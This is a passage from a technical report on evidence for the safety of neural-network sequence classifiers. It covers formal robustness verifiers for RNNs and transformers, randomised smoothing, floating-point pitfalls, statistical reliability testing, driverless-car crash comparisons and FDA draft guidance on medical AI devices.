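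PROVER can also fit several planes to each surface and adjust the mixture to suit the input being certified. In a small worked example with one LSTM cell, using only the best-fitting plane for each surface gave a lower bound of −0.11 on the margin, so the proof failed. A mixture of five planes raised the bound to 0.01, which was enough to complete the proof. On a digit classifier that read each image in seven slices, POPQORN took 2,160 seconds per image for disturbances of the first slice, while PROVER took 348 seconds with mixtures and 65 without. PROVER could certify larger disturbances in late slices than in early ones, because the approximation error from an early slice passes through every later step.

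Ryou and colleagues also applied PROVER to signals closer to those in medical and defence sensing. For spoken commands, they included the conversion from sound wave to frequency bands in the proof. They also verified a human-movement classifier that has four LSTM layers of 256 units each and takes half-second windows of accelerometer and gyroscope data.

Zhang and colleagues objected that earlier certified defences for recurrent networks, including POPQORN, let only one frame of the sequence change at a time. A sequence can be safe against every single-frame change and still fail when several frames change together, as they often do in sensor data because electrical interference or sea noise rarely stops after one frame. Zhang and colleagues' verifier, RNN-Guard, allows every frame to change, though Ryou and colleagues had already let all slices change in some of their image tests. RNN-Guard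 encloses the possible states in two shapes and keeps only their overlap, which tightens the bounds. For an LSTM with 32 units that classifies film reviews, this raised the certified share from 6.80% to 14.81%.

Larger gains came from using the bounds during training, so that the network learns weights that are easier to certify. On film reviews, when each number representing a word could change by up to 0.03, an ordinarily trained LSTM with 32 units had a certified accuracy of 0.41%. Training with POPQORN's bounds raised this to 0.97%, and training with RNN-Guard raised it to 65.29%. Accuracy on undisturbed reviews fell only from 75.24% to 73.94%. However, one pass through the training data took 3,487 seconds instead of 9.4.

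Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, improved the choice of planes again. Their verifier, DeepPrism, chooses the upper and lower planes together to keep the volume and surface area of the space between them small, whereas PROVER fits each plane independently. The table gives the share of 100 test images of digits that each verifier certified when every pixel could change by 0.012, or about 3 grey levels out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

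| Time steps | Units per layer | Layers | RNN-Guard | PROVER | DeepPrism | DeepPrism's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 40% | 45% | 83% | 1.79 |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 25% | 49% | 68% | 3.57 |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 20% | 25% | 59% | 5.25 |
| 4 | 64 | 1 | 53% | 81% | 88% | 3.15 |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 62% | 86% | 93% | 6.18 |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 7% | 14% | 53% | 3.03 |

Lin and colleagues give no unit for the times, but their limit of 120 seconds per image suggests the times are in seconds. Adding units to each layer did not lower DeepPrism's share, but increasing the number of time steps from four to seven cut it from 83% to 53%.

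DeepPrism can also divide the rectangle under each surface into smaller areas and combine the planes fitted to each. For the two-layer network and a change of 0.020, it certified 18% of images with two triangles and 64% with 16 rectangles, which took just under three times as long. For the network with seven time steps and one layer, it certified only 3% for the same change, even with 16 rectangles.

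The results for speech were weaker. On a data set of 35 spoken commands, DeepPrism certified 46% of recordings at a disturbance of −100 decibels and 3% at −80 decibels. Using 16 rectangles raised these figures to 67% and 6%, but took about 30 times as long at −100 decibels. At that level, the largest change is one hundred-thousandth of the recording's peak, which is smaller than one step of 16-bit digital audio recorded at full volume.

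### Refinement at selected time steps

When bound propagation fails, the verifier can split the problem into cases. Lin and Hong's method picks a hidden neuron whose range crosses zero and treats positive and negative values separately. In each case ReLU is a straight line, so the gap at that neuron disappears. The verifier then recomputes the bounds for all later time steps and certifies the input only if it can prove robustness in both cases.

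Their illustration uses the range from −0.04 to 0.09 given above. Before the split, the lowest possible score of the true class is 0.18 and the highest possible score of a rival is 0.21, so the proof fails. After the split, these scores are 0.23 and 0.19 in the positive case and 0.27 and 0.17 in the negative case, so the proof succeeds.

Each split of such a neuron doubles the number of cases, so the method estimates how much each hidden neuron contributes to the score of the true class and keeps only the five most influential candidates. It splits the earliest ones first because a split at an early time step tightens the bounds at every later step.

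Lin and Hong tested plain networks with hidden layers of 16 to 128 units on sequences of 8 to 45 steps, and small LSTMs of 4 to 32 units on up to 7 steps. They used 50 samples from each data set and raised the change permitted at each step, measured as Euclidean distance, from 0.005 to 0.1. For each sample, they tried refinement at the first size of change where bound propagation alone failed. The table shows some of the results, with ReLU as the nonlinear function in the plain networks.

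| Network and data | Time steps | Hidden units | Samples that needed refinement | Certified after refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RNN, colour pictures in slices | 8 | 64 | 50 | 32 |
| Plain RNN, colour pictures in slices | 32 | 64 | 50 | 12 |
| Plain RNN, pen strokes of digits | 30 | 64 | 50 | 10 |
| Plain RNN, pen strokes of digits | 45 | 64 | 50 | 3 |
| LSTM, digits in slices | 2 | 8 | 49 | 38 |
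| LSTM, digits in slices | 7 | 8 | 50 | 15 |

These counts are not directly comparable with DeepPrism's percentages, because the size of the change differs from sample to sample. Lin and Hong also included samples that the network misclassifies, so they prove only that the decision stays the same. They plot running times but don't tabulate them. On average, refinement always took longer than bound propagation alone, and networks with $\tanh$ took longer than networks with ReLU.

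Both papers show that sequence length is the main obstacle. An LSTM that read the ten-second ECG one sample at a time would need 2,500 steps, more than 50 times the longest sequence Lin and Hong tried. A developer can shorten the sequence by feeding in longer slices, as Ryou and colleagues did with movement data, but would then need to show that the proofs still succeed for disturbances of a useful size.

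### Transformers and the verification competition

Transformers are hard to verify because attention multiplies pairs of quantities that both depend on the input. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, describe transformer verification as still at a very early stage. The standard method bounds each product with one plane above it and one below. If $q$ and $k$ both range from −1 to 1, one valid upper plane for $qk$ is $q - k + 1$. It is exact at $q = -1, k = 1$, but at $q = 1, k = -1$ it allows a value of 3 when the true product is −1. Another valid upper plane, $k - q + 1$, is exact at the second point but allows a value of 3 at the first.

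Taking the smaller of the two planes at each point would give a tighter bound, but the result has a fold in it and is no longer linear. Liu and colleagues rewrite it with a ReLU, as $\min(a, b) = a - \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$, so their verifier can apply the bounds that researchers have already developed for ReLU. They ran 1,400 verification tasks on 10 models, including TinyBERT, a reduced version of a well-known language model. All 10 models classify the sentiment of text, and none takes a physical signal as input. Precision improved on most tasks, but verification was somewhat slower.

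Another approach is to design a transformer that is easy to certify. *LipShiFT* (2025) presents a vision transformer with a known limit on how fast its outputs can change as the input changes. If the winning class's lead is larger than the most it could shrink within a given distance of the input, no change within that distance can alter the decision. The paper gives guarantees for a total (Euclidean) change of 36/255, or about 0.14, over the whole image. Developers must use this architecture from the start, so the method cannot certify a transformer already in use.

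The annual neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP, compares general-purpose verifiers on common problems. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025), and 11 teams with 13 tools took part in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer, which discourages guessing.

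The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation on graphics processors with systematic case splitting. Its underlying library supports recurrent networks and transformers, and the competition's problems include a vision transformer set from 2023. A developer can therefore run a mature tool on a sequence model today. Proofs may still fail on models of a useful size, however, and Ladner and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

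### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing offers a guarantee for networks that are too large for bound propagation, but the guarantee is probabilistic. The developer adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the network on each copy and takes the most frequent class as the answer. This procedure turns the original network $f$ into a smoothed classifier $g$:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c} \Pr\left[ f(x + \eta) = c \right], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, s^2 I)$$

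Here $\eta$ is normally distributed noise with standard deviation $s$ at every sample. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the answer of $g$ cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

$$R = \frac{s}{2} \left( \Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B) \right)$$

where $p_A$ is a lower bound on the probability of the most frequent class, $p_B$ is an upper bound on the probability of any other class, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The result holds because the noisy copies of two nearby inputs largely overlap, so the shares of the vote cannot change abruptly between them.

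For the ten-second ECG, suppose that $s$ is 0.1 millivolts and that the network assigns the same class to all of 1,000 noisy copies. The developer can then state with 99.9% confidence that $p_A$ is at least 0.993. With $p_B = 1 - p_A$, the radius is about 0.25 millivolts. Because Euclidean distance combines the changes at all 2,500 samples, the guarantee covers a change of about 0.25 millivolts at a single sample, but only about 0.005 millivolts per sample if every sample changes equally.

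The method uses only the network's outputs, so it can be applied without knowledge of gates, attention or sequence length. However, the device must run the network many times for each decision, and the noise may hide detail needed for a correct diagnosis. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier $g$, so a developer who certifies $g$ and then installs the original network $f$ has no guarantee for the installed product.

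### Properties over a whole region of inputs

For some networks, engineers can go beyond local robustness and prove that a requirement holds for every input in an operating region. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers trained 45 small networks to replace a large lookup table of manoeuvres. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft) and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

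In 2017 Katz and colleagues used Reluplex, an exact verifier for ReLU networks, to check ten properties of these networks. One property requires that a network never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead and flying towards the drone, with both aircraft above stated speeds. They proved that this property holds for all 42 networks to which they applied it. With such a proof, a developer does not have to argue that future encounters within the stated limits will resemble recorded ones.

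Such proofs depend on inputs with a plain physical meaning. An engineer can describe a head-on approach by setting limits on five numbers. Nobody can describe atrial fibrillation this way using the 2,500 voltages in an ECG input. Vehicle tracks fall between these cases. A developer could require, for example, that the forecast for a pedestrian who has stood still for three seconds stays within a metre of that position. For ECG and sonar classifiers, local robustness around recorded examples is usually the only property that engineers can state precisely.

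ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), the international standard on formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, covers both local and regional properties. Under the standard, the developer specifies the property and the set of inputs over which it should hold, then chooses a method that suits the network and its data. The properties it describes include stability (whether the decision stays the same over the set) and sensitivity (how far the output can vary). It also describes how to use formal methods at each stage from design to operation. Because the standard is a methodology, the developer still has to justify the size of the region and the share of inputs that the verifier must certify.

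### Exact arithmetic and floating point

Most verifiers analyse a network as if computers used exact real numbers. In practice, devices use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation, so the order of operations affects the result. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$, which comes out as 0 in double precision when a computer works from left to right and rounds down. Subtracting $2^{53}$ before adding 1 gives the correct answer, 1. The paper argues that a proof about the exact network is therefore not a proof about the deployed network, which computes something slightly different.

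This objection matters in practice. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) efficiently found counterexamples for a trained network that an exact verifier had certified as robust. They also showed how to construct a network that makes an approximate verifier give a wrong result, a method that a dishonest supplier could in principle use to pass a check. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), rounding differences are large enough to invalidate many of the safety proofs from current verifiers.

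Jia and Rinard propose that verifiers should model rounding accurately or allow for it conservatively. A conservative verifier widens its bounds at each operation by the largest possible rounding error and accepts only proofs that still succeed. This restores soundness but certifies fewer inputs. The verifier must also account for the order of operations on the device, which may differ between processors. In 2022 the survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* found only a few verification papers that took floating point into account.

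A more thorough reply is to verify the program that runs on the device. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* describes studies in which researchers write out the network's implementation, usually in C, and verify it as ordinary software. ONNX, the usual file format for exchanging networks, does not contain enough detail for this. The approach looks more practical for a small network with fixed code on a single processor, such as one in a heart monitor, than for a large model on graphics hardware.

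VNN-COMP has changed its rules to address a related problem. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small margin, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. Since 2026, a counterexample must satisfy the input limits exactly, and the organisers run it on a fixed version of the software. If the output meets the conditions only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but the result cannot overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases may still give different results on other implementations. Developers who rely on a proof therefore need to record the exact software and hardware it applies to and recheck it when either changes.

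## The case for statistical evidence from realistic use

Advocates of statistical evidence hold that a heart monitor's safety depends on the probability that it will miss a patient's next dangerous rhythm, which neither a coverage percentage nor a set of proofs gives. A defect that causes one failure in a century of use matters less than an equally harmful one that causes a failure every week, however alarming the rarer one looks in the laboratory. Only test inputs drawn from the operational profile can measure these failure rates, because they include patients, movements and loose electrodes in the proportions found in real use. Such tests also count failures that nobody thought to specify, and they work the same way for an LSTM, a transformer or a human technician.

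### Debug testing and operational testing

The position rests on a distinction in software reliability theory between debug testing and operational testing, which Frankl, Hamlet, Littlewood and Strigini analysed in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (1998). Debug testing looks for failures so that programmers can remove their causes, and Huang and colleagues place TESTRNN in this category. Operational testing estimates reliability by drawing inputs at random from the operational profile. Debug testers choose inputs that seem likely to cause failures, so the share that fails does not indicate the failure rate in use.

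Frankl and colleagues compared debug testing with operational testing by how reliable a program is after programmers have fixed every defect found. Suppose a program has one defect that causes a failure on 1 in 1,000 demands (occasions on which the system must respond correctly) and 50 defects that each cause a failure on 1 in 10 million. If debug testing finds only the 50 rare defects, fixing them lowers the failure probability per demand from 0.001005 to 0.001. An operational test of 5,000 demands has a 99% chance of exposing the common defect, and fixing it lowers the probability to 0.000005.

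This example favours operational testing, but Frankl and colleagues also found cases where debug testing delivers higher reliability. That can happen when testers have good hunches about where the frequent failures lie. Even then, a developer needs an operational test afterwards to learn how reliable the repaired program is.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a system fails on each demand with probability $p$, independently of every other demand. It then passes $n$ demands in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below $p$, a tester needs a run so long that a system no better than $p$ would complete it at most 5% of the time:

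$$(1-p)^n \leq 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation holds because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. To claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 demands, a tester therefore needs about 30,000 demands without a failure. If one failure occurs, the total needed rises to about 47,000.

A system with a true failure probability of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than the claim, can still fail this test, because it has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 30,000 demands. The bound assumes that the inputs follow the operational profile, the tester recognises every failure and the system stays the same throughout. If engineers retrain the network after a failure, the result is a new system, and strictly they have to start counting again.

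### Failure rates too low to test

Moderate targets require a manageable number of demands. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) discusses a network that detects "No Entry" signs at airports and helps to warn pilots while they taxi. The pilots remain the main safeguard, so losing the alert counts as a minor failure, with an allowed probability of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. Pai uses this figure and a fault tree to derive a target of 2 in 10,000 per flight for signs missed by the network. By the zero-failure bound, 15,000 flights without a missed sign would support that target.

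The usual limit for failures that could destroy an aircraft is one in a billion flight hours. The bound then requires 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft, or 342 years for 1,000 aircraft. In 1993 Butler and Finelli, of NASA, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that other statistical methods do not avoid the problem. Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers remove defects, also need far too much testing to support a claim at this level.

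Butler and Finelli also criticised reliance on redundancy. Two separately written programs that each fail once in 30,000 hours would fail together about once in a billion hours if their failures were independent, and testers could check each program in about 90,000 hours. But if just 1 in 1,000 of one program's failures coincides with a failure of the other, the joint rate is more than 30 times the limit. Testers could rule out such a small overlap only by running the very long test that redundancy was meant to avoid. Experiments had already shown that separately written programs sometimes fail on the same inputs. Pai notes that the prevailing guidance for aviation software relies on a rigorous development process and deliberately does not use failure probabilities.

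### Driving tests and driverless fleets

Kalra and Paddock (2016) did a similar calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to safety*. Human drivers in the United States cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the fleet's death rate were 20% below the human rate, it would take roughly 5 billion miles to show the improvement. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release.

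Waymo's robotaxi fleet has since driven a comparable distance, but mostly while carrying paying passengers. *Safety Impact*, a web page that Waymo updates regularly, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways. It used a similar method in a peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), whose results eWeek reports in *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

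Two other comparisons use different data. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, read the crash reports and judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison of insurance claims.

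| Source | Driverless miles | Comparison group | Difference in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Local drivers, no freeways | 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death, 82% fewer with any injury |
| eWeek, on the peer-reviewed study | 56.7 million | Human drivers | 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 96% fewer intersection crashes |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | Local drivers, no freeways | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes, 81% fewer with injury |
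| *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* | 25.3 million | All human-driven cars | 88% fewer property claims, 92% fewer injury claims |
| Same | 25.3 million | Newest human-driven cars | 86% fewer property claims, 90% fewer injury claims |

The evidence is strong for injuries because the difference is so large. Waymo's percentages imply about 3 crashes with serious injury or death, compared with about 58 at the human rate. Waymo says it has too few miles to make a statistical claim about deaths alone. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause only about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even if Waymo had caused none, that would barely be enough to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower.

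The size of the improvement depends heavily on the human crash rate used for comparison. For crashes with injury in San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most and adds an allowance for unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues count only police-reported crashes across the urban area. The rate for Waymo's cars is 90% lower than the human rate on the first measure and about 76% lower on the second. For all police-reportable crashes, however, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate was only 35% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and was 3% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

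Empty cars also affect the comparison, since nobody was on board in about half of the police-reportable crashes of driverless Waymo cars. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that someone was injured in 66% of crashes of human-driven cars and 28% of crashes of driverless cars. The share was 44% for driverless cars with people on board, so occupancy accounts for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with airbag deployment fell about as much as crashes with injury.

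Teoh and colleagues add that a crash rate below the human average does not make a fleet safe, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. They could not calculate rates for other companies because those companies do not publish enough mileage data. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that the current data system could not monitor a large expansion. Waymo also pools results from many software versions, so the record does not measure the version now on the road. Waymo therefore approves each release through its safety case and uses the crash record as a check afterwards.

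### Counting patients and journeys

The zero-failure bound requires independent demands, but the inputs to sequence models are seldom independent. A heart monitor that classifies a ten-second window every second reuses nine seconds of the previous trace each time. Even windows an hour apart come from the same heart and often the same electrode placement, so if the network misclassifies one window, it will probably misclassify others from that patient.

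Suppose a developer records 50 patients for about ten minutes each and obtains 600 overlapping windows per patient, or 30,000 in all. The network makes no errors. Treating the windows as independent, the developer would claim an error rate below 1 in 10,000. Statisticians often correct for this kind of clustering by calculating an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

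Here $k$ is the number of patients, $m$ is the number of windows per patient, and $\rho$ is the correlation between errors on two windows from the same patient. Applying the zero-failure bound to the effective sample size gives these approximate limits:

| Correlation between errors | Effective sample size | Error rate that 95% confidence can exclude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | Above 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 4,292 | Above 0.07% |
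| 0.1 | 493 | Above 0.6% |
| 1 | 50 | Above 6% |

A test without errors cannot show which row applies. A cautious developer would treat the patient as the unit of analysis and claim only that a new patient has less than about a 6% chance of an error in ten minutes of recording. To bring that figure below 1 in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 patients. Recording the same 50 people for a month would show how the monitor performs over longer use, but would not make them more representative of other patients.

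For a trajectory predictor, the unit to count is usually the journey, because one pedestrian crossing the road produces dozens of overlapping tracks. For a sonar classifier, it may be the passage of one ship. Journeys on the same route in the same storm may still be too similar to count separately.

Whether errors are independent matters a great deal for the design of a system, as Pai's airport network shows. It examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign and confirms the sign only after detecting it in enough of them. Suppose the network misses the sign in 10% of images and needs six detections. If the errors were independent, it would fail to confirm the sign on about 1 approach in 20,000. If dirt on the lens made it miss the sign in either all 12 images or none, it would fail on 1 approach in 10.

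### Combining robustness with the operational profile

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, combine robustness evidence with the operational profile by dividing the input space into $m$ small cells. They assume each cell is small enough for every input in it to have the same true label. The integral given earlier for the probability of misclassification then becomes a sum:

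$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} Op_i \,\lambda_i$$

where $Op_i$ is the probability that an input falls in cell $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the probability that the network misclassifies an input from that cell. Zhao and colleagues call $\lambda_i$ the cell's unastuteness, meaning its lack of robustness measured against the true label. The following example has invented values and only three cells, each standing for one kind of ECG input:

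| Cell | Share of use | Misclassified within the cell | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean trace at rest | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| Trace while walking | 0.09 | 0.002 | 0.00018 |
| Loose electrode | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00050 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.00077 |

The network misclassifies about 1 input in 1,300. Loose electrodes account for nearly two-thirds of the errors, although they occur in 1% of use. If their share rose to 5% and clean traces fell to 86%, the error rate would rise to about 1 in 360 without any change to the network. In defence, an adversary may cause such a shift on purpose.

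To apply the formula, Zhao and colleagues measure the smallest distance between two data points with different labels, then make the cells slightly smaller than that. They estimate each cell's share of use from the density of the data, and its error rate by classifying random inputs from inside the cell. A proof can replace this sampling, in which case they count the unproven part of the cell as error. A cell that contains data takes its label from the data, but a cell with conflicting labels counts as completely wrong. An empty cell takes the majority label from the network's own predictions.

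This is the method behind the 62,500-cell example given earlier. In other trials, the result sometimes differed widely from the error on an ordinary test set:

| Data | Ordinary test error | Estimate from the cells |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, sparse | 8.0% | 0.83% |
| Synthetic, dense | 0.79% | 0.52% |
| Handwritten digits | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| Small colour pictures (CIFAR-10) | 8.5% | 23.4% |

Zhao and colleagues attribute the low estimates for synthetic data to those networks being robust, and the high estimates for pictures to those networks not being robust. Where data are sparse, the vote in empty cells may also affect the estimates, because a network that misclassifies a whole empty cell supplies the wrong label and is then marked as entirely correct. Zhao and colleagues concede that the vote relies on a strong assumption if the network performs very badly in some regions.

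Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge other difficulties. The method treats successive inputs as independent, which is wrong for overlapping windows. It also assumes that inputs are spread evenly within each cell and that errors in the estimates for different cells are independent, which they call hard to justify. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of input values, so a developer could never examine them all for an ECG with 2,500 samples. For images, they compressed each input to 8 or 16 numbers and examined only the most frequent cells. Even so, each of the 23,000 cells for CIFAR-10 took 6.74 seconds to examine, which adds up to about 43 hours if run one after another.

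A cautious developer can examine cells that cover 99% of use and assume the network always fails in the rest. But the remaining 1% then adds 0.01 to the estimated error rate, so the developer can never claim a rate below 1 in 100. To claim 1 in 10,000, the developer would need to examine cells that cover more than 99.99% of use. Developers can at least estimate the operational profile from unlabelled recordings, which cost much less than recordings that a cardiologist has read.

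### Conservative Bayesian inference

A developer usually knows something about the system before an operational test begins. Bayesian inference starts with a prior, a probability distribution describing the assessor's beliefs about the failure rate, and updates it with test results. But an assessor can seldom justify a complete distribution, and its exact shape can strongly affect the result. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues set out in 2011, requires only a partial belief and uses the least favourable distribution consistent with it.

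For example, the assessor may be confident to degree $\theta$ that the failure probability $p$ is no more than a small value $\epsilon$, and may want to claim that it is no more than a larger value $b$. The least favourable prior places probability $\theta$ exactly at $\epsilon$ and the rest just above $b$. After $n$ independent demands without a failure, the confidence in the claim is at least

$$\Pr(p \leq b \mid n) \;\geq\; \frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

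With $b$ at 1 in 10,000 and $\epsilon$ at 1 in 100,000, the number of failure-free demands needed for 95% confidence depends on the prior belief:

| Prior confidence $\theta$ | Failure-free demands needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |

Strong prior evidence can therefore cut the test to less than a third of the 30,000 demands that the zero-failure bound requires, but weak prior evidence does not shorten it. In 2020, Zhao and colleagues used a method of this kind to extend Kalra and Paddock's calculation for autonomous vehicles, but they did not show where the prior evidence should come from. The cell-based model is an attempt to supply that evidence. Other possible sources are proofs, records of the development process and experience with an earlier version, though turning any of them into a figure such as 80% still requires judgement.

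The same formula supports Butler and Finelli's conclusion for very low failure rates. If the claim is one failure in a billion hours, a million hours without a failure multiplies the odds in its favour by at most 1.001. Almost all the confidence then has to come from evidence the assessor had before the test.

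## What medical device regulators ask for

Medical device regulators, like authorities in the other sectors, hold that no single measurement can justify putting a neural network into service. They argue that test coverage, proof and operational testing all rest on assumptions, any of which can be wrong. They therefore also want evidence about the intended use, the data, the validation of the finished product, later changes and performance after release.

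Suppose most of the atrial fibrillation recordings in an ECG developer's collection came from one hospital, whose recorders leave a faint electrical hum in the signal. The network may learn to recognise the hum instead of the rhythm. It will still score well on test recordings from the same collection. A verifier may prove it robust around each one if the permitted change is too small to mask the hum, and the tests may reach full coverage. An operational test would expose the fault only if it included enough patients from other hospitals. The quickest way to find the fault is to ask where the recordings came from. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives similar examples from medical imaging in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). In one, all the diseased cases come from the same instrument, and in another, the melanoma pictures include a ruler.

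When a cardiologist's readings are used as labels, they determine which output counts as correct in a test and which class a proof has to preserve, so neither method can reveal a systematic mistake in the readings. The device's intended use determines how many errors are tolerable. A missed arrhythmia does less harm if a technician checks every recording than if the monitor alone decides whether to alert a doctor.

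The FDA also warns that testing before release may not fully control the risks, because patients, diseases and input data change afterwards. Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring* reports the agency's view that retrospective tests and static benchmarks can establish a baseline but are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions.

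This is a strong argument about what can go wrong, but it does not settle how much evidence of each kind is enough.

### Data and validation in the FDA's draft guidance

According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA has authorised about 1,450 devices that use AI. Most came through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. Novel devices of low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route. High-risk devices need premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must supply clinical evidence.

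The January 2025 document is a draft, and even the final version would contain recommendations, not binding rules. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* includes the planned final version on its B-list, which holds the agency's lower priorities. That fiscal year ended on 30 September 2026. In June 2026 the Congressional Research Service described final guidance on change control and on cybersecurity, but mentioned no final version of this document.

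The FDA recommends that manufacturers keep test data away from the model's developers and, in general, collect them at different sites from the development data. It suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. Using separate sites directly addresses the problem of the hospital hum, provided that the test sites use different recorders. The manufacturer should also describe the recording equipment and conditions, including whether patients were walking, resting or standing.

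The draft also covers the reference standard, the best available evidence of each patient's true condition. If clinicians supply it, the manufacturer should report how many took part, their qualifications, how much they disagreed and how they resolved it. The manufacturer should set the study protocol and success criteria in advance and not adjust the model after seeing the test results.

The FDA also recommends comparing a diagnostic device with a clinician, another validated device or standard care on the same patients. The DeepRhythmAI study described earlier made a similar comparison between the model and technicians. Recordings from ordinary wear, like those in that study, expose a network to real noise, but an overall detection rate does not show how performance changes as the noise gets worse.

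### What a sensitivity of 95% shows

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a device detects. Suppose an ECG classifier detects atrial fibrillation in 190 of 200 recordings that contain it, with one recording per patient. Its measured sensitivity is 95%, but another 200 patients would probably give a slightly different figure. The FDA therefore recommends a confidence interval with every estimate. One common choice is the Wilson interval, where $\hat p$ is the measured share, $n$ is the number of recordings and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

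$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here the interval runs from 91.0% to 97.3%. A manufacturer can compare the lower end with a performance goal set in advance. This device would meet a goal of 90% but miss a goal of 92%, although the measured sensitivity is above both.

The same 190 detections can support much weaker conclusions once other facts about the study are known. The cases below use invented numbers to illustrate three checks in the draft.

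| Case | Detected | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recording from each of 200 patients | 190 of 200 | 95% | 91% to 97% |
| Only recordings made while walking | 14 of 20 | 70% | 48% to 85% |
| All other recordings | 176 of 180 | 98% | 94% to 99% |
| A quality filter rejected 20 further positive recordings | 190 of 220 | 86% | 81% to 90% |
| Five recordings from each of 40 patients | 190 of 200 | 95% | 87% to 98% |

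The second and third rows show why the FDA wants results for subgroups as well as for the whole population. Six of the ten misses occurred while patients were walking, which the overall figure does not show. The interval for walking is wide because it is based on only 20 recordings. The FDA expects manufacturers to recruit enough patients for a statistically firm result in a subgroup only if they make a specific claim about that subgroup.

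The fourth row concerns software that discards poor recordings before they reach the network. This filtering may remove difficult cases and make the network seem to perform better than it does. The FDA recommends checking how many recordings the filter rejects and recalculating performance as if the network had misclassified all of them. The check is relevant to robustness because noise and loose electrodes are likely reasons for rejecting an ECG.

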